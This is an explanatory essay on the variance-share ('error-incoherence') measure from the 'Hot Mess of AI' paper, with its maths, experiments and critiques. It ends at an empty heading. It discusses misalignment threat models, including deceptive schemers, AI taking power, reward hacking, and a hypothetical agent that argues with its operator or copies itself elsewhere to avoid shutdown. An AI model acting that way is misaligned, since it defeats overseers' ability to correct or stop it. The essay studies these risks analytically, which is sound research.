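# What variance-share statistics can and cannot reveal about AI goal coherence

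## How a model's error is split into bias and variance

A large language model generates text by drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, or fail it in two different ways. To learn how the model goes wrong, a tester has to run it many times and look at the spread of outcomes. Part of the error will appear in every run, and the rest will vary from run to run. Statisticians separate the two parts algebraically with the bias–variance decomposition. In 2026, AI safety researchers began to argue over whether the decomposition also bears on a larger question: will advanced AI systems do harm by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, or by acting inconsistently?

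The debate began with *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's Fellows Program. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the variance in a model's outcomes by its total error and treated the resulting fraction as a sign of the kind of failure to expect. When the fraction is near 0, the model errs the same way every time, which they link to misalignment, the concern that an AI system will competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend. When it is near 1, the errors change from run to run, and they compare such failures to industrial accidents. Critics answered that the fraction leaves out how large the errors are and has little to do with goals. Geneticists and psychologists have had a similar dispute over heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences.

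### One task, many runs

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task, with its own random sampling. The target is the outcome the task's designer wanted, such as the correct option in a quiz or a program that passes its tests. A scoring rule converts the gap between the outcome and the target into a score, and the error is the average score over runs. The simplest scoring rule is squared distance.

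Suppose the target is 10 and four runs of a model give 12, 14, 12 and 14. The runs miss by 2, 4, 2 and 4, and the error is the average of the squared misses (4, 16, 4 and 16), which is 10. The average outcome is 13, which misses the target by 3, so the squared bias is 9. This is the error that remains after averaging over runs. Each run is 1 away from the average outcome, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 1. The squared bias and the variance add up to the error of 10.

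This works for any numbers. Write $y$ for the target, $f$ for the outcome of a run and $m$ for the average outcome over runs. The miss in a single run has two pieces, $f - y = (f - m) + (m - y)$, and squaring it gives

$$(f-y)^2 = (f-m)^2 + 2(f-m)(m-y) + (m-y)^2.$$

Now average over runs. The quantity $m-y$ is the same in every run, and $f-m$ averages to zero because $m$ is the average of $f$. The middle term therefore drops out:

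$$\underbrace{\text{average of }(f-y)^2}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(m-y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{average of }(f-m)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

If an outcome is a list of numbers, we apply the same steps to each entry and add the results. On a multiple-choice question, squared bias is roughly the model's tendency to choose one particular wrong option, and variance is its tendency to switch between options. For these questions, Hägele and colleagues mostly use a related formula based on cross-entropy, which also splits error into two parts.

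The derivation does not explain why an error repeats. Squared bias is the error that remains after averaging, whether it comes from a missing fact or a wrong aim. Hägele and colleagues divide bias in theory into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended. They judged that the latter played no meaningful part in their tasks, but they did not measure the two separately.

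The decomposition also needs a target. Without one, bias is undefined, so there is no total error from which to calculate variance's share. Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from a set of safety questions and let models reply in free text. They could convert the replies into numerical vectors and measure how much the vectors varied, but they could not calculate what fraction of any error this variance made up.

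### A fixed model instead of a retrained one

Statistics courses teach bias and variance in a different setting. There, the statistician repeatedly trains the same kind of model on fresh samples of data and measures how much the predictions differ between the trained copies. High variance in that setting is a symptom of overfitting, where the model has fitted random quirks in its training data. High bias suggests that the model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn.

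Hägele and colleagues trained no new models, except small ones for a toy experiment. They took a trained model and introduced the variation when running it. On two question sets, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they put ten different random selections of worked examples before each question and sampled three answers per selection, for 30 runs per question. On safety questions and coding tasks, they ran the model 30 times. The textbook formula also has a third term, for noise in the targets. They set it to zero, which assumes that the answer keys contain no mistakes.

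Some errors that count as variance across retrainings count as bias across repeated runs of one finished model. For example, the order of the training data might happen to make a model get a fact about one drug wrong. Retraining might well remove the mistake, so the textbook definition counts it as variance. But the finished model repeats it in every run, so here it counts as bias.

At the opposite extreme, a model run on a single fixed prompt with sampling randomness switched off has no variance, whatever its errors are like. The models in the toy experiment also run without sampling randomness, but they vary because they start from 4,096 random points. In this literature, "variance" always means variance over whatever the experimenter chose to vary, and a different choice can shift error between bias and variance.

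### The variance share of a task set

For a whole collection of tasks, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances, add up the errors, and divide:

$$\text{variance share} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and Hägele and colleagues call it error-incoherence. In their blog post on the paper, they explain that they care mainly about the make-up of the error rather than how often errors happen, and that they divide by the total to separate the two.

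The variance share is one sum over all tasks divided by another, rather than an average of each task's share. Tasks with a lot of error therefore count for more, and a task the model always gets right doesn't affect the result because it adds zero to both sums.

### Pass or fail

The formula is easiest to understand when each run can only pass or fail. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, with 1 as the target, and let the model pass a given task with probability $p$. A passing run has no error and a failing run has a squared error of 1, so the error is the failure rate, $1-p$. The average outcome is $p$, which falls short of the target by $1-p$, so the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$. For the variance, a fraction $p$ of runs lie $1-p$ above the average and a fraction $1-p$ lie $p$ below it:

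$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Squared bias and variance add up to $(1-p)\big[(1-p)+p\big] = 1-p$, as they should. The variance share is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

On a single pass/fail task, the share of error due to variance is the pass rate. It holds no further information.

| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
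| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

A model that passes one time in ten and a model that passes nine times in ten have the same variance, 0.09. Their variance shares are 0.1 and 0.9 because the first model's total error is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. At a pass rate of exactly 1, the share is undefined because the variance and the total error are both zero.

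With many tasks the share stops being a restatement of the score. Write $q_i = 1-p_i$ for the failure rate on task $i$. The variance on that task is $q_i(1-q_i) = q_i - q_i^2$, and the share of the set becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i (q_i - q_i^2)}{\sum_i q_i} \;=\; 1 - \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i q_i}.$$

Two models that each pass half of all tests can have different variance shares. Suppose the first always passes the same half and always fails the other half. Its failure rates are all 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change them, and its share is $1-1=0$. If the second passes every test half the time, its failure rates are all 0.5, the fraction is $0.25/0.5$, and its share is 0.5. The models would tie on a leaderboard, but users would quickly notice the difference because retrying helps only the second. With two attempts at each test, it passes three quarters of them at least once, on average.

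So the variance share does measure something real. It is the probability that, if we pick one failed run at random from the whole task set and run that task again, the new run passes. Task $i$ supplies failures in proportion to $q_i$, and a rerun of it passes with probability $1-q_i$, so averaging gives the formula above. This fits the observation Hägele and colleagues start from, that resampling often fixes a failure.

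The variance share for a set of tasks weights each task by how often the model fails it. If a model always fails one task and fails another in a tenth of its runs, the shares on the two tasks are 0 and 0.9, which average to 0.45. The share for the pair is only about 0.08, because ten out of every eleven failures come from the first task.

The coin-flipping model has a share of 0.5, though some readers will have expected 1 because its failures could hardly be more random. Hägele and colleagues describe a share of 1 as the case in which errors are random. That description is misleading for pass/fail outcomes, where the share gets close to 1 only as failures become rare. This puts a ceiling on the share of a model that fails often, however random its failures are.

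*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) provides a convenient vocabulary for it. That paper splits the variance in a fixed model's scores into "prediction variance", which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, and "data variance", which comes from some questions being harder for the model than others. For pass/fail scores, prediction variance is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is the top half of the variance share divided by the number of tasks. Data variance is the spread of the failure rates across tasks. Call it $V$, and call the average failure rate $\bar q$. The average of $q_i^2$ is then $\bar q^2 + V$, and

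$$\text{variance share} = 1 - \bar q - \frac{V}{\bar q}.$$

Since $V$ cannot be negative, the share can never exceed $1-\bar q$, the average pass rate. A model that passes 30 per cent of its tests has a share of at most 0.3, reached only if every test is equally hard for it. For the coin-flipping model, $V$ is zero, so the share equals this maximum. For the model with the fixed half, $V$ is 0.25, the largest value possible at that pass rate, and the last term reduces the share to zero. This limit applies only to outcomes with two values. If a task has several possible wrong answers, a model that never finds the right one can still vary among them, so its share can be higher than its pass rate.

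Hägele and colleagues applied this scoring to SWE-bench, a set of real software issues in which a model has to change a code base so that certain tests pass. They ran each model 30 times on 500 issues and recorded which unit tests passed. They treated each test as a pass/fail case as above, averaged over the tests within each issue, and then summed over issues. A run that hit a limit of 250 messages or one hour counted as having left the code unchanged. A model that ran out of time on an issue in every run would therefore show pure bias on that issue, even though running out of time is not a goal.

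An estimate of the variance share from 30 runs is slightly low on average. The average outcome comes from the same runs used to measure the scatter around it, which moves one thirtieth of the variance into the squared bias. A true share of 0.60 comes out near 0.58. Hägele and colleagues report that 30 samples give stable estimates, and an offset of that size would not change the trends they describe.

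### Five things called coherence

The measure's name has caused at least as much trouble as its arithmetic. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the listing for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses "incoherence", while the later text of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Between the two versions, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argued that the paper switched between its technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term.

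The variance share measures coherence only in the sense of whether a model makes the same errors across runs of the same task. The share is low when the errors repeat and high when they vary. People also use "coherence" to mean at least four other things.

The variance share doesn't show whether errors within one transcript are correlated, because the formula uses only each test's failure rate. Suppose a coding model misreads the specification at the start of half its runs and then follows that misreading consistently, so all ten tests fail in those runs and all ten pass in the others. Suppose a second model passes or fails each test independently, with probability 0.5. Each test has a failure rate of 0.5 for both models, so both get a variance share of 0.5, even though only the first model's errors are correlated within a run.

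When people say that a system stays coherent over a long job, they often mean that it *makes few errors*. The variance share doesn't measure this. In the table above, a model that fails once in a hundred runs has a share of 0.99. The LessWrong post pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed. He also wrote that the measure is separate from how overall error changes with capability and from how self-consistent a model's successful runs are. The formula treats two successful runs as the same outcome even if they took entirely different routes.

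In decision theory, coherence means having *self-consistent preferences*. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea is incoherent in this sense, because no ranking of the three drinks fits its choices. Such an agent might still make the same choices in every run, and its variance would then be zero. Detecting the cycle requires comparing answers to different questions, but the variance share measures only how an answer differs from its target and from other runs of the same question.

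The hypothesis behind the paper grew out of something close to this sense. In a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023, six people ranked 60 entities, among them AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions, by coherence. The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) would explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was free of self-undermining behaviour. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that even these measure more than one thing. Somebody with many tangled and unrelated aims fits a single simple goal badly but need not work against himself, as a person does who keeps making and dropping the same resolution. None of the three descriptions covers whether an entity repeats its mistakes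 when it faces the same task again.

People who worry about misaligned AI mostly worry that it will steadily pursue an aim. Goal coherence in this sense is the degree to which a system's actions serve the same aims across situations, times and runs. The variance share measures only differences between runs, and it is calculated from outcomes, which are indirect evidence of aims. An agent that wants to avoid being switched off might argue with its operator in one run and quietly copy itself elsewhere in the next. If the scoring rule records which of these it did, the difference between the runs adds to the variance. If the rule records only whether the agent let itself be switched off, both runs count as the same failure, and all of the error is bias.

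## The case that the variance share shows how AI systems will fail

In the best-known argument for catastrophic AI risk, developers build a system far more capable than people, with a goal slightly different from the one they intended. The system pursues that goal so effectively that taking power from humans becomes a useful step. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in his 2023 essay that this argument depends on the system being consistent as well as capable, since it has to keep pursuing the same goal. He doubted that it would, and the case for using the variance share to predict how AI systems will fail grew out of that doubt.

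His hypothesis, the "hot mess" theory, is that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. Humans, apparently the cleverest animals, hold conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He observed that when language models misbehave, they do something ill-conceived, and a small change to the prompt or the random seed might have led to something else. They almost never misbehave because they put a clear goal ahead of their instructions. He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very tight constraint on behaviour, which should get harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

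He first tested the idea by collecting opinions. Four people drew up the list of 60 entities. Five people ranked them by intelligence and were told to judge what each entity was capable of, ignoring how well it used its abilities. Six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody knew the hypothesis, and each ranker got the list in a different random order. Among living creatures, AI models and organizations alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

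The rankings came from scientists who knew Sohl-Dickstein personally, and he called the survey a pilot. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may find it harder to work out what a clever entity is trying to do. A crow would then look messier than a sea anemone only because observers understand fewer of its actions, and rankings by human judges can't rule this out. The variance share avoids the problem because a program can compute it from repeated runs without anyone judging what the model was trying to do.

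### Longer runs

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen3 models. All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The tasks were GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected or having its training objective changed.

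For the science questions in GPQA, the researchers asked Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models to give a probability for each option instead of choosing a letter, which let the models avoid needless variance. A model that rated two options equally likely could assign one half to each in every run, but if it had to choose a letter, it might pick a different one each time. The results had the same pattern in the ordinary format.

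They then sorted each model's questions by how long the model reasoned on average, divided them into equal groups and calculated the variance share of each group. For SWE-bench they sorted by the number of actions the model took. The share rose with length on all the tasks, which they call their most robust finding, but the size of the rise varied. On SWE-bench, o4-mini's share started higher than o3-mini's but rose less steeply. On GPQA the Qwen3 models all followed nearly the same line, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

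The safety questions are the closest of these tasks to what people worry about, but the evidence from them is less clear-cut. Hägele and colleagues plotted only those multiple-choice sets that had a noticeable trend, so the plots can't show how common the trend is. They plotted every set of the free-text versions, where they could measure variance but not its share of error. With a few exceptions, the variance rose with the length of reasoning. In one example, which they chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between the two available answers on almost every run.

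Questions that take longer also tend to be harder, so a second experiment compared longer and shorter runs of the same question. It split each GPQA question's runs at that question's median amount of reasoning, and SWE-bench runs at the median number of actions. Both groups covered the same questions and had similar accuracy, but the variance share was substantially higher in the longer runs.

When two groups of pass/fail runs have the same average failure rate, their variance shares can differ only because one group's failures are more concentrated on particular tests. This is the case for the two models above that each passed half of their tests.

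This experiment doesn't establish that long reasoning makes errors inconsistent. A run may become long because the model is struggling and trying several approaches, in which case the length is a symptom of the difficulty. Hägele and colleagues also lengthened the reasoning deliberately, using the settings that control how much a model may reason before it answers. For Sonnet 4 these ranged from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Higher settings improved accuracy, and they slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. If length by itself caused inconsistency, we would expect the share to rise.

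They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself. To look for signs of this, they counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. On GPQA, they found no clear relation between this count and the variance share. On MMLU, the share was higher when "Wait" appeared more often, which is the opposite of what successful self-correction would produce.

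Their explanation for the main trend is that variance accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. This is plausible but incomplete, because bias can accumulate too. Imagine an agent that drifts off course by a fixed amount $\delta$ at each step and also gets an independent random push with variance $\sigma^2$. After $T$ steps, the fixed drift adds up to $T\delta$, so the squared bias is $T^2\delta^2$, while the variance is only $T\sigma^2$. The variance share is therefore

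$$\frac{T\sigma^2}{T^2\delta^2 + T\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T\delta^2+\sigma^2},$$

which falls as the run gets longer. To get a rising share, we need something else, such as small early differences that grow. Two runs of a coding agent might open different files at the start and end up making unrelated changes. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism.

The calculation also shows why it is informative that the variance share didn't fall with length. One commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought the length result trivial, reasoning that harder tasks lead to more mistakes and that mistakes are variance. But a mistake that a model makes every time is bias, so the share could have fallen.

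### Larger models

The results for model size are less consistent. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) on 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models got larger, the variance share fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy.

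To see which part of the error would eventually dominate, they fitted a separate trend to each. The error of language models often falls as a power of model size, so that each tenfold increase in size divides the error by about the same factor. Suppose that squared bias and variance both behave like this, with squared bias equal to $BN^{-\beta}$ and variance equal to $WN^{-\omega}$ for a model with $N$ parameters. Then

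$$\text{variance share} = \frac{WN^{-\omega}}{BN^{-\beta}+WN^{-\omega}} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{B}{W}N^{-(\beta-\omega)}}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\omega$, bias shrinks faster than variance and the share tends to 1 as models grow. If $\omega$ is larger, the share tends to 0. The starting values $B$ and $W$ affect only how large models must be before the share gets close to its limit.

For instance, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, so its variance share is 0.1. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in size divides the squared bias by 10 and the variance by about 3.2. A model a hundred times larger then has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of about 0.1. Its total error has dropped from 10 to 0.19, but its variance share has risen to 0.53. Squared bias and variance can therefore both fall sharply while the remaining errors become less consistent.

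In the Qwen3 results, bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. In the hardest group, variance fell more slowly than bias. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA. When they tested two other model families on MMLU, the variance share on the hardest questions trended upward for Google's Gemma 3 but not for Meta's Llama 3.

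Readers disagree about how to summarize the relation between model size and the variance share. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that Gemma 3's share fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the fifth, and says the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. David Johnston, who defended much of the "Hot Mess" paper in the comments, called the relation unclear. These results don't seem to warrant the prominence that the "Hot Mess" paper's abstract gives to the cases where larger models had higher shares.

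Sohl-Dickstein's own summary, in a reply under the post, is easier to defend. He wrote that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent on a fixed task, but longer tasks do reliably make them less consistent. People give more capable models longer tasks, so he expects future systems' errors to be less consistent overall.

That forecast depends on which of two opposing changes is faster. As models improve, hard tasks become easy, and on easy questions the share falls with model size. Meanwhile, people move on to harder tasks, where the share is higher. Hägele and colleagues have some evidence on this. When they fitted the share to reasoning length and model size together, length had the stronger effect. But the fit covers only one family of models answering fixed sets of questions, and it doesn't measure how quickly people will lengthen the tasks they delegate.

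### A model that imitates an optimizer

On an ordinary benchmark, it is hard to tell whether a model repeats an error because it can't do the task or because it has a different goal. Hägele and colleagues therefore built a toy task with a single known goal. They trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that minimizes a quantity step by step. They wanted to know whether a model would first learn the goal or how to reach it.

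The quantity to minimize is a function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 (x-b)^{\top}A(x-b),$$

which has the shape of a bowl with its lowest point at $b$. The matrix $A$ determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. It has a condition number of 50, which means that the bowl curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. The result is a long, narrow valley. The steepest way down from most places leads towards the valley floor, not along it to $b$, so reaching the lowest point takes many well-chosen steps.

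A hand-written program generated the training data by taking 4,096 downhill steps of length 0.005 from each of 20,000 random points. This produced about 80 million examples of a position and the correct next step. Hägele and colleagues wrote the numbers as strings of digits and signs so a model could predict a step one symbol at a time, as a language model predicts text. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters.

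In training, a model always saw positions that the correct program had reached. In the test, it received a starting point and predicted a step, the testers' code added that step to the position, and the model predicted the next step from the new position. This continued for 2,048 steps, and nothing corrected the model's mistakes. Hägele and colleagues repeated the test from each of the 4,096 starting points, which were the only source of variation.

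They measured a model's distance from the goal with a formula that takes the shape of the bowl into account:

$$\|x-b\|_A^2 = (x-b)^{\top}A(x-b) = 2f(x).$$

The squared error is therefore exactly twice the height above the lowest point. A model that had learned to head skilfully for some other point $c$ would finish near $c$ from every start, so it would have a large bias and little variance. A model that had learned the right goal but took clumsy steps would finish at scattered points around $b$, with little bias and a large variance.

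Bias and variance were both lower in the larger models, but bias fell much faster with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. In every model, the variance share rose as the steps went on. It levelled off sooner in the smaller models because they lost the correct path and stalled, so their endpoints stopped spreading. The larger models followed the path for longer.

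This is the most direct evidence for the view, since the experimenters knew exactly what the goal was. But a small model that stalls halfway down the valley can have a large bias without aiming at the wrong place. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects on these grounds that bias from a lack of ability isn't the same as bias from a tendency to pursue the wrong thing. Some of the fall in bias could reflect larger models stalling less. Johnston replied that the result is still evidence that models learn the right target first, and that the open question is how strong that evidence is.

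This set-up also could not test the usual worry about misalignment, which is that training may fit several goals equally well and the model could learn any of them. All the training examples led to the same lowest point, so nothing in the data favoured a different goal. A test of that worry would need at least two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in the test.

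### From the make-up of error to the kind of risk

The argument from these measurements to AI risk is that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Over repeated runs of one task, it will keep producing the outcome it was aiming for, so its errors will be mostly bias. Sohl-Dickstein applied this even to a deceptive schemer, a model that pretends to share its developers' goals while working towards its own. He wrote that such a model would consistently achieve an outcome nobody else wanted, so its failures would show up as bias.

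A high variance share should then point to failures with no common aim. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The harm could be enormous, but the AI wouldn't have planned it. In reply to a question in the critical post about why anyone should take comfort from a model with a tiny bias and a much larger variance, Sohl-Dickstein said that any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies of the model and change over time. In the 2023 essay he had mentioned another advantage, that people would notice an incoherent system throughout its development, whereas a consistent but subtly misaligned one might cooperate until its interests diverged from ours.

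Johnston gave the inference a firmer basis than the paper does. He started from a claim often associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. On this view, training eventually produces a general ability to achieve goals but only loosely constrains which goals the system pursues. In an unfamiliar situation, the system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. Johnston argued that its failures would then be consistent, because a system that knows the best way to reach its goal has no reason to choose at random unless a random choice is at least as good. He cited an agent trained to collect a coin in a platform game, which learned to move right instead and did so reliably.

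Johnston thought it unstable for a system to be competent and still pick a different wrong goal in each run. To work towards a complicated goal over several days, a system has to preserve a lot of information about the goal and what it has already done. If it loses that information overnight, it may start the next day with another goal and undo its earlier work. It would then make little progress, even though it had the ability to do better. He concluded that there is some tension between highly inconsistent failures and the general competence that the argument for catastrophe assumes.

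If capabilities do *not* generalize further than alignment, an advanced system in an unfamiliar situation will be more likely to blunder than to pursue the wrong goal skilfully. Blunders may be random or depend on irrelevant details of the situation, so they need not repeat. A high variance share is therefore more likely than it would be if capabilities did generalize further, and observing one is evidence that they don't.

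How far they should shift depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. If someone starts with even odds that capabilities generalize further, and thinks a high share is half as likely if they do as if they don't, then observing a high share should move the odds to one to two. If they think it is nine tenths as likely, the odds should move only to nine to ten. Nobody has estimated this ratio, and Johnston claimed to know only which way the evidence pointed, not whether it was good. He commented that a well-calibrated account would treat the paper as very slight evidence that far more capable systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming. One of the paper's authors also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

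Sohl-Dickstein has more confidence in the extrapolation. He pointed out that regular trends in the error of small models have often continued in much larger ones. He expects measured trends in the parts of the error to be a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. The comparison is strongest for total error, where researchers have tested such trends over a wide range of model sizes. The trend in the variance share changes direction between easy and hard questions, so it is riskier to extend.

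Sohl-Dickstein argued that developers work to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. He was answering the objection that AI companies will train the inconsistency away because they are trying hard to build systems that carry out long tasks reliably. In his view, this objection confuses the amount of error with its make-up. A model with no error left in training would be a perfect optimizer and would also fit its training goal perfectly, so the important question is which kind of error remains in a very capable model that falls short of this.

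He is right that we can't tell from a fall in total error which part fell. But developers' methods may not reduce bias and variance equally. Averaging several answers reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues mention training methods that concentrate a model's probability on its better responses, and describe the effect as essentially a reduction in variance. If companies rely heavily on such methods, the variance share could fall without anyone setting out to lower it.

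Their more theoretical argument adds little support. They note that a language model is a dynamical system, something that moves from state to state according to fixed rules, and that almost no such systems optimize a fixed goal. The critical post responded that almost none produce grammatical English either, yet developers have trained models that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that every interesting property takes work to instil. That gives us no reason to expect AI systems to acquire the right goal before they can pursue a goal reliably, so the argument has to rest on the experiments.

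Hägele and colleagues also make an exception to their forecast for badly specified training objectives, where they expect bias to dominate. If developers reward the wrong thing in training, a more capable model will get better at pursuing it, and its errors will be consistent. They therefore recommend relatively more work on badly specified objectives and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Their claim that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely applies to goals that nobody trained the model to have.

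### Evidence from 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of more capable ones. An appendix to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports a re-measurement from October 2026 that used the original code and partly reproduced the result for model size. In both Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the largest model had a higher variance share than the smallest. But four alternative measures of inconsistency fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family tested. The appendix attributes the disagreement to how the original scoring rule averages answers. Whether larger models are sometimes less consistent therefore depends on the measure used, at least for these families.

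Figures exist for how much the newest models' results vary between runs, but not for what share of their error this variation makes up. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of difficult software tasks with partial credit, includes repeated runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Leading models of the same period can evidently differ a great deal in consistency, which makes it hard to identify a single trend in consistency as capability increases.

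Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would have low variance shares if the benchmark counted only full credit as a pass. With pass/fail scoring, the share can't exceed the pass rate, and Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6 per cent of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4 per cent. Bias would therefore make up at least 73 per cent of either model's error, even though most of their runs earned at least 40 per cent of the available credit.

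## The case that the share hides how large the errors are

The best-known criticism of the variance share is based on a hypothetical model. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which LessWrong user RobertM posted on 4 February 2026, supposes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it scores close to the maximum for incoherence. RobertM asked why anyone should infer from this that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to their interests.

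If we read the second number as squared bias, the total error is 0.001001 and the share is 0.999. A model that fails a pass/fail task once in a thousand runs has almost exactly these figures. Any model that becomes very reliable at such a task therefore ends up with a share near 1, whatever causes its few remaining failures.

RobertM's broken model, which always gives the same answer, is the opposite case. Suppose it always chooses A on a four-option quiz whose correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. It gets three quarters of the questions wrong, but its variance share is 0, so it counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM added that a rock would do equally well. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a rock has no variance share until someone specifies what it was meant to do and how to compare its outcomes with that. David Johnston thought such cases were irrelevant because the paper tries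 to project what happens at high capability. His objection seems fair for the rock, but not for the model with an error of 0.001, which is very good at its task.

### A family of models that improves in every respect

The objection matters more for trends than for single models. Suppose, in a hypothetical family of models, squared bias is $0.10N^{-0.5}$ and variance is $0.05N^{-0.25}$, where $N$ is a model's size divided by the smallest model's size.

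| Size $N$ | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.01875 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.83 |

From the smallest model to the largest, squared bias falls by a factor of 100, variance by a factor of 10 and total error by a factor of 25. Variance's share of the error rises from 0.33 to 0.83 because variance falls more slowly than squared bias. By the paper's definition, the largest model is by far the most incoherent of the four. Yet its outcomes vary less than the others', while most people who read that description would expect it to behave more erratically.

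Suppose we score each model pass/fail on 10,000 tasks and rerun every task it fails. On average, the smallest model fails 1,500 tasks, then fails 1,000 of those again and passes the other 500. The largest model fails 60, then fails 10 of those again and passes the other 50, so it has fewer repeated failures and fewer failures that pass on the rerun.

We can still learn from the share that retrying fixes five in six of the largest model's failures, compared with one in three of the smallest model's. The share also shows where further work would reduce error most. Removing all of the largest model's variance would cut its error from 0.006 to 0.001, whereas removing all of its squared bias would cut it only to 0.005. For the smallest model, removing the bias would help more.

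Hägele and colleagues tested averaging as a way to reduce variance. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32 answers, and compared the averages of different groups. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. If we average groups of ten answers in the invented family, the largest model's error falls by three quarters, from 0.006 to 0.0015. The smallest model's error falls by less than a third, from 0.15 to 0.105, but that is ten times as large a reduction in absolute terms. Hägele and colleagues also note that averaging is impractical when a model acts in the world, since we usually can't reset the world between attempts.

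We can't conclude from the rising share that larger models in this family are less consistent, more dangerous, or safe. Their safety depends on how much harm each failure does and how often people use the model. If people ran the largest model a thousand times as often as the smallest, they would see forty times as many failures, even though each run would be twenty-five times less likely to fail. We can't calculate the difference in failure rates or in total failures from the share.

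A much worse model could also have a share of 0.83. If squared bias stayed at 0.10 and variance grew to 0.50, the share would be the same, but the total error would be 0.60, a hundred times that of the largest model in the table. Pass/fail scoring rules this out, but squared distance allows it. In an appendix where they plot bias against variance, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the share can rise either because total error has grown while bias stayed fixed or because bias has fallen and reduced the total error.

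### Model size and task length

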